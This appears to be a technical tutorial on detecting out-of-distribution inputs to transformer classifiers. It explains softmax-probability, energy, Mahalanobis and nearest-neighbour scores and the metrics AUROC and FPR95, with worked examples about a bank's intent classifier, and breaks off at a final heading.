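# Out-of-distribution detection methods for transformer language models

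## Deciding what counts as out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data a machine-learning system's builders had in mind. In a language system, a detector scores each incoming text by how unusual it is, and the system can then decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase, or hand the text to a person.

A bank's assistant might sort customers' messages into a fixed list of intents, such as reporting fraud, ordering cheques or changing a PIN. Suppose one customer asks it for a lasagne recipe and another asks how to open a share-trading account, and neither request belongs to any intent on the list. The recipe request is far-OOD because it comes from another domain. The trading question is near-OOD, since it comes from the right domain but has an intent the system does not cover. A plain classifier will still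 assign each message to one of its intents, so the customer with the trading question may get a confident answer about something else.

In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on two kinds of out-of-distribution request. They took the fifteen banking intents in a public dataset, held out five (transfers and account balances among them), and trained RoBERTa, a widely used transformer from 2019, on five examples of each of the other ten. The detector caught 97.0% of requests on unrelated topics but only 78.4% of requests for the five held-out banking services. Accuracy on the ten supported intents was 83.8% in both tests, so a stricter setting in one of them does not explain the gap.

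### From text to hidden states, embeddings and logits

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from other tokens, so "balance" gets different vectors in a message about an account and a message about yoga. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The base version of RoBERTa has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it produces 120 hidden states for a ten-token message.

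Most detectors require a single vector, called an embedding, for the whole text. One way to get it is to put a special token in front of every text and use that token's hidden state, as Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) did in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. Another is to average the hidden states of all tokens.

A classification head uses the embedding h to choose among K intents. It computes Wh + b, where W is a learned table of weights with one row per intent and b is a learned offset. The K resulting numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all K results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three intents become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

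An intent classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the known intents, so it can't assign any probability to "none of these". Even a lasagne recipe gets a probability for each intent, and the top one may be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

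The signals available to a detector depend on the type of transformer. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, reads the whole text at once, so each hidden state can draw on the words before and after its token. Builders usually add a classification head on top. A decoder, such as Llama or Qwen, predicts the next token, and each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire text. A decoder has a logit for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, rather than for each class, such as "report fraud". Unlike an encoder with a classification head, it also provides a probability for the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token.

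### The detector: a score and a threshold

A detector can use any of these quantities to compute a score s(x) for a text x, which it compares with a threshold λ. If higher scores mean more anomalous texts, the detector flags x when s(x) > λ. Zhang and colleagues accepted the classifier's top intent only if its probability exceeded a cut-off, so their score in this form is one minus the top probability. Many papers, including the one by Uppaal and colleagues, use the opposite sign, which a reader has to flip before comparing formulas. A common choice of λ leaves about 95% of ID texts unflagged.

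### In distribution, relative to a reference set

A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the reference set, the examples on which the builder fits the detector. The transformer's earlier training on similar texts does not make a text ID. RoBERTa's pretraining, its initial training on a huge general collection of text, almost certainly included many recipes, but the lasagne request is still OOD for the bank. Uppaal and colleagues also state in a footnote that the task's dataset defines ID, not the pretraining data.

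Whether a query counts as OOD depends on the reference set, as the dataset behind the banking test shows. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced this dataset, CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It contains 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of those intents. One query, about whether rice is still good after three days in the refrigerator, is ID in CLINC150 because food expiry is among the 150 intents. It would be far-OOD for an assistant that covers only the banking intents. Another query, a request to move 100 dollars from savings to checking, is ID for Larson's 150-intent system but near-OOD for Zhang's, which lacks the transfer intent.

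Deciding which queries are out of distribution takes some care even when the list of intents is fixed. Larson and colleagues found that only about 69% of the queries crowd workers wrote for prompts meant to elicit out-of-list queries fell outside the list.

The literature has no single definition of out of distribution (OOD). Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, found the term ambiguous and split it into four meanings. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the relevant distribution depends on the application. For most classification tasks it uses the distribution of labels, so a text is OOD if its true label is not one of the known classes. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also define OOD by a list of known classes, because a large language model applied to a task without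 further training has no task-specific training set to compare against. A general-purpose assistant may have no such list, which makes the reference set much harder to choose.

### Errors and harmful requests are separate problems

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated misclassification detection and OOD detection as separate problems. Misclassification detection identifies inputs that the classifier gets wrong, while OOD detection identifies text that comes from a different distribution from the training data. For example, a customer who writes "something is off with my card payment" may be expressing a supported intent in words that fit two of them. The message is ID even if the classifier picks the wrong intent. A classifier can also be right about OOD text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative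 sentences in movie reviews. It was right on 93.8% of held-out movie sentences and on 94.4% of Yelp reviews, which are OOD because they are about businesses.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that whether an input is OOD depends only on the task and its training data, not on how accurate the classifier is.

The two problems get confused because many detectors use the classifier's uncertainty as their score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this uncertainty is about which known label applies, so a classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence. They think better scoring rules cannot fix this mismatch. Their experiments use images, and they grant that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The objection is still a good reason to treat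 a classifier's uncertainty as only a proxy for whether an input is OOD, and to test it on the kind of OOD text the system will receive.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats a third task, harmful-content filtering, as OOD detection. It fits a detector on about 40,000 harmless prompts and treats any large deviation as a possible threat. Its OOD class includes adversarial prompts, toxic text and off-topic queries. That may suit a general assistant whose reference set covers a wide range of ordinary requests. At the bank, however, harmful messages and unfamiliar ones are not always the same. The recipe request is OOD but harmless, while a polite question about keeping cash deposits below the reporting limit should worry the bank even though it may look much like the supported messages about deposits.

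### Semantic shift and background shift

A text can be OOD for different reasons. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic features, which help predict its label because their distribution varies with it, and background features, whose distribution is the same for every label. A semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, typically because a new class has appeared. Their example is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift is a change in domain or style while the classes stay the same, as when a classifier of film reviews is given book reviews. Other papers call background shift covariate or non-semantic shift.

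This division is idealised because it assumes that the two sets of features are independent. In real text, a word can belong to both. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's brakes. Arora and colleagues therefore classify a pair of datasets by whichever shift dominates.

Semantic and background shift line up with near-OOD and far-OOD fairly well. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, near-OOD data differ from ID data only by a semantic shift, and far-OOD data add an obvious change of domain. For the bank this gives:

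| Message | Semantic shift | Background shift | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud report in ordinary wording | No | No | ID |
| A question about share trading | Yes | Little or none | Near-OOD |
| A request for a lasagne recipe | Yes | Yes | Far-OOD |
| A fraud report in heavy slang | No | Yes | Background shift alone |

Papers disagree about the last row. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), near-OOD covers both semantic shift and background shift. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) uses news headlines as in-distribution data. It classes unseen news categories and tweets on similar topics as near-OOD, reviews as far-OOD, and texts in other languages as "distinct-OOD". A result on "near-OOD" text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing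 which datasets were used.

Whether a detector should flag a pure background shift depends on how accurate the classifier remains. The movie-review classifier was just as accurate on Yelp reviews, so flagging them would only have discarded good predictions. But accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when Arora and colleagues trained a model on SNLI and tested it on MNLI. Both datasets contain sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, but MNLI takes its text from other genres.

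### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's performance depends on its threshold, so researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises the trade-off between detecting OOD texts and raising false alarms over all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a simpler interpretation, which for OOD detection is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID text.

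Suppose four ID texts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD texts score 4, 5, 7 and 8. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair an OOD text with an ID text. The OOD texts with scores 4 and 5 each outscore three ID texts, and those with scores 7 and 8 each outscore all four. The OOD text therefore has the higher score in 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875, which some papers print as 87.5.

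An uninformative detector gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Values below 0.5 mean that OOD texts tend to look less anomalous than ID texts. For example, Arora and colleagues measured 0.451 for a detector based on the classifier's top probability when RTE, another set of sentence pairs, was ID and SNLI was OOD.

AUROC does not reflect how often OOD texts arrive. When one class is much rarer than the other, Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which changes with the proportion of each class.

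FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, describes a single threshold. It fixes success on one class at 95% and reports the error rate on the other. Papers disagree about which class to fix:

- Uppaal and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID texts, and report the share of OOD texts that slip through.
- Ganguly and colleagues set it so that the detector catches 95% of OOD texts, and report the share of ID texts that it flags by mistake. Arora and colleagues report the same quantity as FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall.

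The two can differ a lot on the same scores. In the example above, with four texts per class, reaching 95% means getting all four right. To accept every ID text, the detector needs a threshold of at least 6, so it also accepts the OOD texts at 4 and 5, an error rate of 50%. To catch every OOD text, it needs a threshold below 4, so it wrongly flags the ID text at 6, an error rate of 25%. AUROC, by contrast, stays the same if the classes swap roles and the scores change sign.

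Whether to hold the catch rate or the false alarm rate fixed depends on which mistake does more harm. Larson and colleagues considered a missed OOD query worse for a dialogue system, because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm only prompts the user to try again. Their view favors holding the catch rate fixed and measuring false alarms. A bank that sends every flagged message to a paid employee might prefer to hold the false alarm rate fixed and measure the catch rate.

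### What data the builder has

The choice of method starts from the available data. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, sort the field into three groups: methods that use OOD examples, methods that use only ID texts with their labels, and methods that use only ID texts without labels. Roughly, the data open these options:

| Data | Methods open to the builder |
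|---|---|
| ID texts with labels | Scores from a classifier's probabilities or logits; distance from the centre of each class |
| ID texts without labels | Distance from the nearest reference texts or from their overall mean; probability under a language model |
| ID texts plus outliers | The methods above, as far as labels allow; training a detector on the outliers, or adding a "none of these" class |

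Most research assumes that developers have labelled ID texts but no outliers. The bank would be in that position at launch, with examples of every supported intent but no record of what else customers will ask. Developers of translation or summarisation systems often have no class labels.

Training a detector without labels saves money, but Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such a detector must fail if what it learns is independent of the labels that define ID. In their example, the features of a network trained on unlabelled photographs of faces responded only weakly to eyebrows and mouths, and a detector built on those features could not pick out unfamiliar facial expressions. Full independence is an extreme case, and the experiments used images. But a bank could have a milder form of the problem if its embedding groups messages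 by topic and puts "raise my card limit" next to "lower my card limit" when its assistant supports only one of the two.

Training outliers help most when they resemble the OOD inputs the detector will receive in use. Lang and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled OOD examples usually perform well, but that collecting the examples is slow and expensive. No collection can cover everything people might write, and a small one can bias the detector towards the kinds of outlier it contains. For example, a bank's detector whose only training outliers were recipes and sports questions could still fail to flag a customer's request to trade shares.

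## Scoring with a classifier's outputs: softmax probability and energy

A bank that has trained an intent classifier on labelled messages can use it to detect OOD messages without further training. Two common scores, maximum softmax probability and energy, are simple functions of the logits the classifier already computes.

### Computing the two scores

Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K classes. With a temperature T added, the softmax gives class k the probability

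p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The temperature T is a positive number, set to 1 by default. Raising it makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order, so the top intent stays the same.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later detectors. A familiar text should have a high MSP, so the anomaly score is 1 − MSP.

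The energy score uses only the denominator of the softmax:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP. Large logits make the energy very negative, so a higher energy means a more anomalous text. (Their threshold rule uses −E(x), with the opposite sign.)

Suppose a classifier with three intents produces these logits for two messages, with T = 1:

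| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 3, −3, −4 |
| Sum of exponentials | 2,991 | 20.2 |
| MSP | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Energy | −8.0 | −3.0 |

Each of message B's logits is 5 lower than the corresponding logit for message A. This divides every exponential by the same number, about 148, which cancels in the softmax. MSP therefore depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy rises by 5. Liu and colleagues express the relation as log MSP = E(x) + z_max, where z_max is the top logit. For both messages, the energy and the top logit nearly cancel, leaving a log MSP of −0.003.

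They also give a real example from an image classifier, in which an in-distribution photograph and an out-of-distribution one had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

### Does the size of the logits mean anything?

Energy's extra information helps only if familiar texts tend to get larger logits, and the usual training loss does not require this. That loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. It depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding the same amount to all of a text's logits leaves it unchanged. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits. In principle, two classifiers could give identical probabilities for every message even if one had its lowest energies on fraud reports and the other on lasagne recipes.

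In practice, a training step on a correctly classified text usually lowers that text's energy. The step raises the top logit, which dominates the sum of exponentials, and lowers the others. But it also changes weights that all texts share, so it may lower the energy of an out-of-distribution text, such as a recipe request, and nothing in the loss raises that energy again.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that in image models, ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and OOD inputs tend to have higher remaining logits. The difference in top logits helps energy separate the two groups, but the difference in remaining logits makes this harder. Energy sums the exponentials of all the logits, so high remaining logits make an OOD input look more like an ID one, whereas they lower its MSP.

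This matters more when there are many classes. Suppose an assistant with 150 intents gives one message a logit of 8 for a single intent and 0 for the rest, and another message a logit of 3 for every intent. The energies are almost equal, at −8.05 and −8.01, but the MSPs are 0.95 and 0.007. An MSP detector would flag the second message, while an energy detector would hardly distinguish it from the first.

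Energy can also reflect differences between classes. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits on ID data, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. It therefore estimates the average logit of each class on ID data and subtracts it before computing the energy. This requires storing only one number per class, but it can't correct a shift that raises all the logits of a particular text.

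### The argument from density

Liu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to prefer energy, namely that it tracks how probable an input is. With T = 1, they define the density of inputs as p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Taking logs gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. Under this definition, the inputs with the highest energy are the least probable. MSP lacks this property because its log is the energy plus the top logit, which tends to be larger for ID inputs and so offsets their lower energy.

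The algebra is correct, but the definition of p(x) is the weak step, because almost any score can be exponentiated and normalised into a density. The density defined by the classifier's logits matches the distribution of ID texts only if training makes it match. Cross-entropy training doesn't do that, because adding the same constant to all of a text's logits changes the energy but not the loss.

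Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier with a second objective that lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model itself. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as OOD data. Scoring by log p(x) gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the MSP of the same network. MSP also did better on the other three OOD sets.

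Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 on the same pair of datasets using the energy of an ordinary classifier. So energy worked better in a network that was not trained to model density. The two networks also differed in other ways, but the comparison makes it unlikely that energy detects OOD inputs by approximating their density. A simpler explanation is that familiar inputs often produce large top logits.

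For text, *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) also adds noise-contrastive estimation to the ordinary classification objective, training the model to tell real data from samples of a known noise distribution. Training with outliers is another way to make energy reflect how familiar an input is. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal energy under such training is a linear function of the probability that an input is ID.

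### What temperature changes

Temperature affects the two scores differently. At a low temperature, MSP's ranking depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, while at a very high temperature it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits. T therefore controls how much the weaker classes count. With only two classes there is a single gap, so temperature cannot change MSP's ranking. It also cannot help MSP separate messages A and B, because their gaps are the same.

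Energy approaches the negative of the top logit as T falls towards zero. As T grows, its ranking approaches that of the negative of the average logit, which is a poor measure of familiarity. For example, a message with logits of 4, 4 and 4 has a higher average than message A, so it looks more familiar at a high temperature, even though the classifier scores all three intents equally. At T = 1 the ranking is sensible, because message A has the lower energy (−8.0, compared with −5.1).

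Experimental results are consistent with this. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 towards 1,000 in the energy score, ID and OOD images became harder to tell apart. They recommend T = 1, although they credit ODIN, an earlier image detector, with showing that temperature scaling can improve OOD detection. On text, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) got their best results with T between 0.5 and 1 in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*.

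### Results on text, from word vectors to transformers

Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments predate transformers and used small networks. With a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, MSP separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether MSP could detect subjects left out of a topic classifier's training. Its AUROC was only 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, but 0.95 for one trained on 40 of the 52 subjects in Reuters news.

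The weakest result, 0.61, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on words from weblogs. The tagger's average top probability on those words was 93%. It reached 0.80 on words from tweets, which are less similar in style to newspaper text than weblogs are.

Detection depends on how a score ranks inputs, so softmax probability can be useful even when it is high on OOD inputs. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on random noise still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because its confidence on digits was usually higher.

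Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether pretraining improves MSP. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, and took OOD texts from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and news sentences. The older models represented a text by its word counts or by word vectors learned in advance (word2vec and GloVe). Averages over the five datasets were:

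| Classifier | AUROC | ID reviews flagged when catching 95% of OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.542 | 88.4% |
| Recurrent network, word2vec | 0.493 | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 0.725 | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.831 | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | 0.881 | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 0.884 | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.887 | 43.0% |

Some of the older models did worse than chance. On newsgroup posts, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.17, so it usually assigned higher confidence to discussions of motorcycles or computer hardware than to film reviews.

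Better classification does not explain the transformers' advantage. Among the older models using word2vec, a recurrent network was more accurate on SST-2 than a convolutional network (87.5% against 85.3%) but much worse at detection (0.493 against 0.695). The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain the advantage either, since GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse data and the pretraining task may both contribute.

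RoBERTa had the best average AUROC but raised more false alarms than either BERT model. The difference was largest when the OOD texts were image captions. In that test, RoBERTa flagged 61% of ID reviews and had an AUROC of 0.89, while BERT Base flagged 22% and had an AUROC of 0.93. Someone who needs to catch nearly all OOD texts would have chosen the wrong model by looking only at average AUROC.

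The first evidence that energy works better than MSP came from images. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and averaged its results over six OOD datasets. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted 51.0% of OOD images and energy 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. So the gain was concentrated around particular thresholds, including the 95% one.

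Wu and colleagues found a larger gain on text, though their classifier for the 150 intents of CLINC150 was a recurrent network, not a transformer. Energy caught 68.1% of the out-of-list queries, against 41.4% for MSP. F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 44.9 to 69.6. Accuracy on the supported intents also rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.7%, whereas a stricter threshold normally lowers it.

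### Why a classifier can be confident about foreign text

Part of the reason is the exponential function in the softmax. With three classes, a top logit that is 6 above both others already gives a probability of 0.995. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. The proof does not carry over directly to BERT and RoBERTa, whose standard classification heads keep every number in the final embedding between −1 and 1, but even a limited gap between logits can give a probability close to 1.

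The other reason is that the classifier learns features that separate the known classes, and these features may also occur in out-of-distribution text. If "stolen" reliably separates fraud reports from orders for new cheques, a message about a stolen bicycle may get a large logit for fraud and small ones for everything else. Energy does not solve this problem, because the large fraud logit makes the message look in-distribution under both scores.

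Li and colleagues report a severe case with BART, an encoder-decoder transformer. They trained it on sentence pairs from MNLI and tested several uncertainty scores, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID pairs. More than 95% of SNLI pairs were also accepted, which is no better than random scoring. That is perhaps excusable because SNLI is mainly a background shift from MNLI, but so were over 92% of pairs from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

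Ambiguity in the input causes the opposite error. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were unusually uncertain about ID photographs that show several of the known classes at once. Separating these photographs from OOD ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, the ambiguous message about a card payment may get a low MSP even though it is ID.

Histograms of ID and OOD scores show these failures. In Wu and colleagues' histograms, the MSPs of both groups cluster near 1, while the energies are more spread out and overlap less. Hendrycks and colleagues show that RoBERTa trained on SST-2 has overlapping confidence scores on film reviews and news sentences, so no threshold separates the two cleanly.

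MSP scores can cluster near 1 without overlapping. If ID texts score 0.9999 and OOD texts 0.999, they fall in the same histogram bar, but the ranking is still perfect, and plotting log(1 − MSP) would separate them visibly. This transformation does not help when the two groups' scores overlap. Rounding can also make distinct scores tie, because in 32-bit arithmetic the MSP becomes exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. Computing log(1 − MSP) directly from the logits avoids these ties.

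### When to start with these scores

MSP and energy are sensible first choices when a trained classifier is already in use. They need no second model or stored reference embeddings, and they add only a few operations per class to the classifier's usual computation. The builder needs held-out ID texts to set the threshold and some realistic OOD texts to check how many the method catches. Li and colleagues object to the whole approach but describe MSP as still highly competitive on benchmarks.

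The choice between MSP and energy may depend on whether the bank has access to the logits. If an outside provider hosts the classifier and returns only probabilities, the bank can compute MSP but not energy, because the softmax has already removed any shift common to all the logits. If the bank has the logits, it can get both scores with almost no extra computation and compare them on its own messages, especially near-OOD requests.

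## Measuring distance from known examples

A distance-based detector compares a message's embedding with the embeddings of the reference texts, rather than using a classifier's logits. The further the message is from those texts, the higher its score.

The steps are the same for every kind of distance:

1. Run each reference text through the transformer once and keep its embedding.
2. Decide whether to normalise the embeddings, which means dividing each one by its length so that only its direction remains.
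3. Fit the detector. For Mahalanobis distance this means computing averages and variances. A nearest-neighbour detector only stores the embeddings.
4. Embed each new text in the same way and compute its distance, which is the score.
5. Set the threshold on ID texts held out from step 3. A stored text is at distance zero from itself, so reusing the reference texts would make ID scores look too low.

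### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike, although embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the reference embeddings are centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second and no correlation. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. Two new texts compare as follows:

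| | Text at (3, 0) | Text at (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance from the centre | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviations from the centre | 1.5 | 3 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 3² / 4 = 2.25 | 1.5² / 0.25 = 9 |

The second text is nearer in ordinary distance but more anomalous, because the reference texts hardly vary in its direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of correlated numbers, so the detector needs a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance of an embedding h from a mean μ is

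D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the same calculation as in the table, but along the directions in which the reference embeddings are uncorrelated. The detector measures how far h lies from μ in each direction, squares that distance, divides it by the variance in that direction, and sums the results. *ReMaD* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which rescales the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and then uses ordinary distance. Whitening moves the two texts above to (1.5, 0) and (0, 3).

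### Class means, a single mean and relative distance

With labelled reference texts, the detector computes a mean μ_c for each class c and scores a text by its distance from the nearest one:

s(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which the detector computes from each reference text's deviation from its own class mean. A bank with 100 examples per intent can therefore estimate Σ from all its messages instead of only 100. Using one matrix also requires assuming that every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If that holds, ranking texts by this distance is the same as ranking them by their probability density under the best-fitting class.

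Without labels, the detector uses a single mean μ₀ and a covariance Σ₀ around it. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) built such a detector from the 15,000 training queries of CLINC150 with their intent labels removed.

The third version, relative Mahalanobis distance, comes from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. It subtracts the distance under the single-mean Gaussian, which serves as a background model:

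s(x) = min over c of D_c(h) − D₀(h)

Apart from constants, this is the log of a likelihood ratio between the background Gaussian and the best-fitting class Gaussian.

The three versions can disagree completely. For example, if two equally common classes are centred on (−5, 0) and (5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions, the combined reference texts have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 26 and 1.

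| Position of the new text | Nearest class mean | Single mean | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), exactly at a class mean | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 3), off to one side of a class | 9 | 9.96 | −0.96 |

The single-mean detector gives its lowest possible score to the midpoint, where there are almost no reference texts. The relative detector detects the midpoint but can't distinguish the third text from the first. The two classes don't differ along the second axis, so any deviation along that axis adds equally to both distances and cancels out.

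Ren and colleagues wanted that cancellation for near-OOD inputs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and used the similar CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The two sets differed in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the many remaining directions added similar amounts to every image's distance and hid the difference. Relative distance removed most of this noise and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

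Ren and colleagues also tested relative distance on text, using BERT on CLINC150. With pretrained BERT, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the intents, plain distance scored 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that don't help distinguish intents, which left little for relative distance to cancel.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine distance

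The embeddings of reference texts may not follow a Gaussian distribution. An intent such as "report fraud" could form several separate clusters, for stolen cards, suspicious transfers and so on, with its mean in the empty space between them. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) assumes no particular distribution and needs no labels. It normalises all embeddings, measures the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every reference embedding, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score.

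Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For normalised embeddings u and v, the squared ordinary distance is exactly twice the cosine distance:

‖u − v‖² = 2 (1 − cos(u, v))

A k-th-neighbour detector therefore ranks texts the same way with either one. A detector can also measure the cosine distance to the nearest class mean, which requires less storage but again summarises each class by a single point.

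A larger k makes the method less sensitive to stray examples in the reference set but can make rare intents look anomalous. With k = 1, one recipe request left in the bank's reference set by mistake would make other recipe requests look familiar, while with k = 10 it would take ten such mistakes. But if an intent has only five examples, the tenth neighbour of any message with that intent belongs to another intent, so supported messages start to look anomalous. Using validation data, Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet reference set, the best k fell to 10. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the k-th.

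In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 29.2% of OOD images and Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 37.9%. These are averages over five OOD datasets. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of them, but its average was worse because it accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the images in the other two. All their experiments used images.

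### Mahalanobis distance on customer intents

The main early evidence on text comes from Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained intent classifiers on three datasets and compared MSP with the distance to the nearest class mean, computing both from the same trained network. The datasets were CLINC150; ROSTD, whose OOD queries are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional; and SNIPS, which has seven intents, some of which they repeatedly held out at random. The results below are averages of ten runs. "CNN" is an older convolutional network using GloVe word vectors.

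| Dataset and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | ID queries flagged when catching 95% of OOD, MSP | The same, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, RoBERTa | 0.971 | 0.984 | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| CLINC150, CNN | 0.941 | 0.952 | 26.4% | 16.4% |
| ROSTD, RoBERTa | 0.993 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| ROSTD, CNN | 0.952 | 0.981 | 22.2% | 7.6% |
| SNIPS, RoBERTa | 0.953 | 0.976 | 25.5% | 12.3% |
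| SNIPS, CNN | 0.937 | 0.871 | 24.4% | 49.3% |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance roughly halved the false alarms on CLINC150 and SNIPS and cut them by more on ROSTD. The SNIPS figures varied widely between splits, depending on whether a split separated two easily confused intents.

Most of the remaining errors on CLINC150 were of two kinds. Some queries were mislabeled, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as OOD even though weather is a supported intent. Others closely resembled a supported intent. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message, but CLINC150 only has an intent for sending text messages. Podolskiy and colleagues call such queries the greatest challenge for the method.

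### Why it suits fine-tuned transformers

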